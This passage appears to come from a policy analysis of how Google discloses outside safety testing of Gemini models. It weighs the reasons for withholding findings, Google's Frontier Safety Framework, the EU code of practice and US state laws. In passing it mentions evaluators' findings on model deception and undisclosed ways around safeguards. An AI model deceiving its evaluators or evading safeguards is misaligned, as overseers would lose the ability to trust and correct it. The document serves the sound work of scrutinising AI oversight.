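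The reception of Gemini 3 was milder. The commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter who objected to the unnamed testers also suggested that known testers could confirm the basic facts on release day, including that they found nothing alarming, and publish fuller reports later. This would take little effort from Google and would not delay a release if the testers had finished their main work by then.

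### Reasons for withholding detail

Some information from these tests should stay private because it would help people cause harm. Examples include a transcript showing which questions drew accurate answers about a nerve agent, a working exploit, and a way around the model's safeguards that Google hasn't yet fixed. Testers also want to keep their prompts out of training data, and some prefer not to publish at all. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that UK AISI and CAISI preferred not to publish some of their testing.

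Google has given a few reasons of its own for leaving details out. It told the institute that it publishes "high level summaries appropriate for the risks being evaluated". It also chose the survey answer that it keeps no record of testers' prompts, "protecting evaluator IP" (intellectual property). In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind mentions confidentiality, security and proprietary information as limits on what it would share with governments. But Google's summary of the outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro gives no reason for leaving out the scores.

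These reasons justify different omissions:

| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous information | Prompts, answers, and the stages of an attack where the model helped most | Number of groups, time spent, the meaning of "moderate" |
| Security | Details of an attack until Google has fixed the weakness | Success rates, or silence after the fix |
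| Testers' confidentiality | Unpublished prompts, and names where a tester objects | The number of testers, or leaving names out of a report after giving them to the press |
| Commercial secrecy | Details of unreleased products or of how a model works | Whether a finding led to a change |

Testers' confidentiality probably explains more of the omissions than it first seems to. Few organisations do this work, so a detailed account of a method can identify the group that used it. The wording of one finding on Gemini 2.5 Pro already suggests that the tester was Apollo Research. If a tester had asked to remain anonymous, Google would have good reason to describe that tester's methods only in outline. Google could still publish the total number of groups and the total days they worked.

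Google could also, without much risk, report the changes it made in response to outside testing. For example, saying that it retrained a model after a finding on deception, and that the rate then fell by half, would not help an attacker. It would show that outside testing had made the model safer, which Google would presumably like to demonstrate. It would also be useful to know if Google made no changes.

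### What the framework and the EU code require

Version 3.1 of Google's framework, published in April 2026, leaves outside involvement largely to Google's judgement. Even when a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind involves external experts only "as needed". The framework sets no minimum number of testers or length of access, and it does not commit Google to publishing the testers' findings.

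Under the framework's main provision on disclosure, Google aims to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". This may include the design and results of evaluations. Google judged that no model up to Gemini 3 Pro had reached a CCL, so the provision would not have applied to any of them. Google also reviews its own compliance with the framework at least once a year, and its corporate governance bodies examine the result.

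The new version also makes it easier for Google to decide that an updated model does not need another full assessment. Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance used to be enough to require one, but now Google must also believe that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI law, is stricter about outside testing. Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories can do without independent evaluators only if they have already shown the model to be comparably safe or can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. A company might use the first exception for an update such as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

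The code also describes what adequate access could include. Its examples go well beyond filters switched off:

- the model's internal activity and its written reasoning
- the version with the fewest safety measures
- relevant training data and the results of past evaluations
- budgets for computing power and staff.

Under the code, companies may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' permission. Google's stated policy of keeping no record meets that requirement. The black-box access it gave evaluators for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of several of the code's examples, but the code requires adequate access, not everything on the list. None of these provisions requires a company to publish what its evaluators found.

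According to the Future of Life Institute, laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The summary must include "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". This would make it harder for a company to defend saying nothing about outside testing, but it could probably comply with one sentence that names no tester and gives no result.

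Illinois goes further by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an outside auditor each year, give the auditor access to unredacted material, and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations under its own safety framework, so if the framework calls for outside testing only "as needed", the auditor would have little to check on that point.
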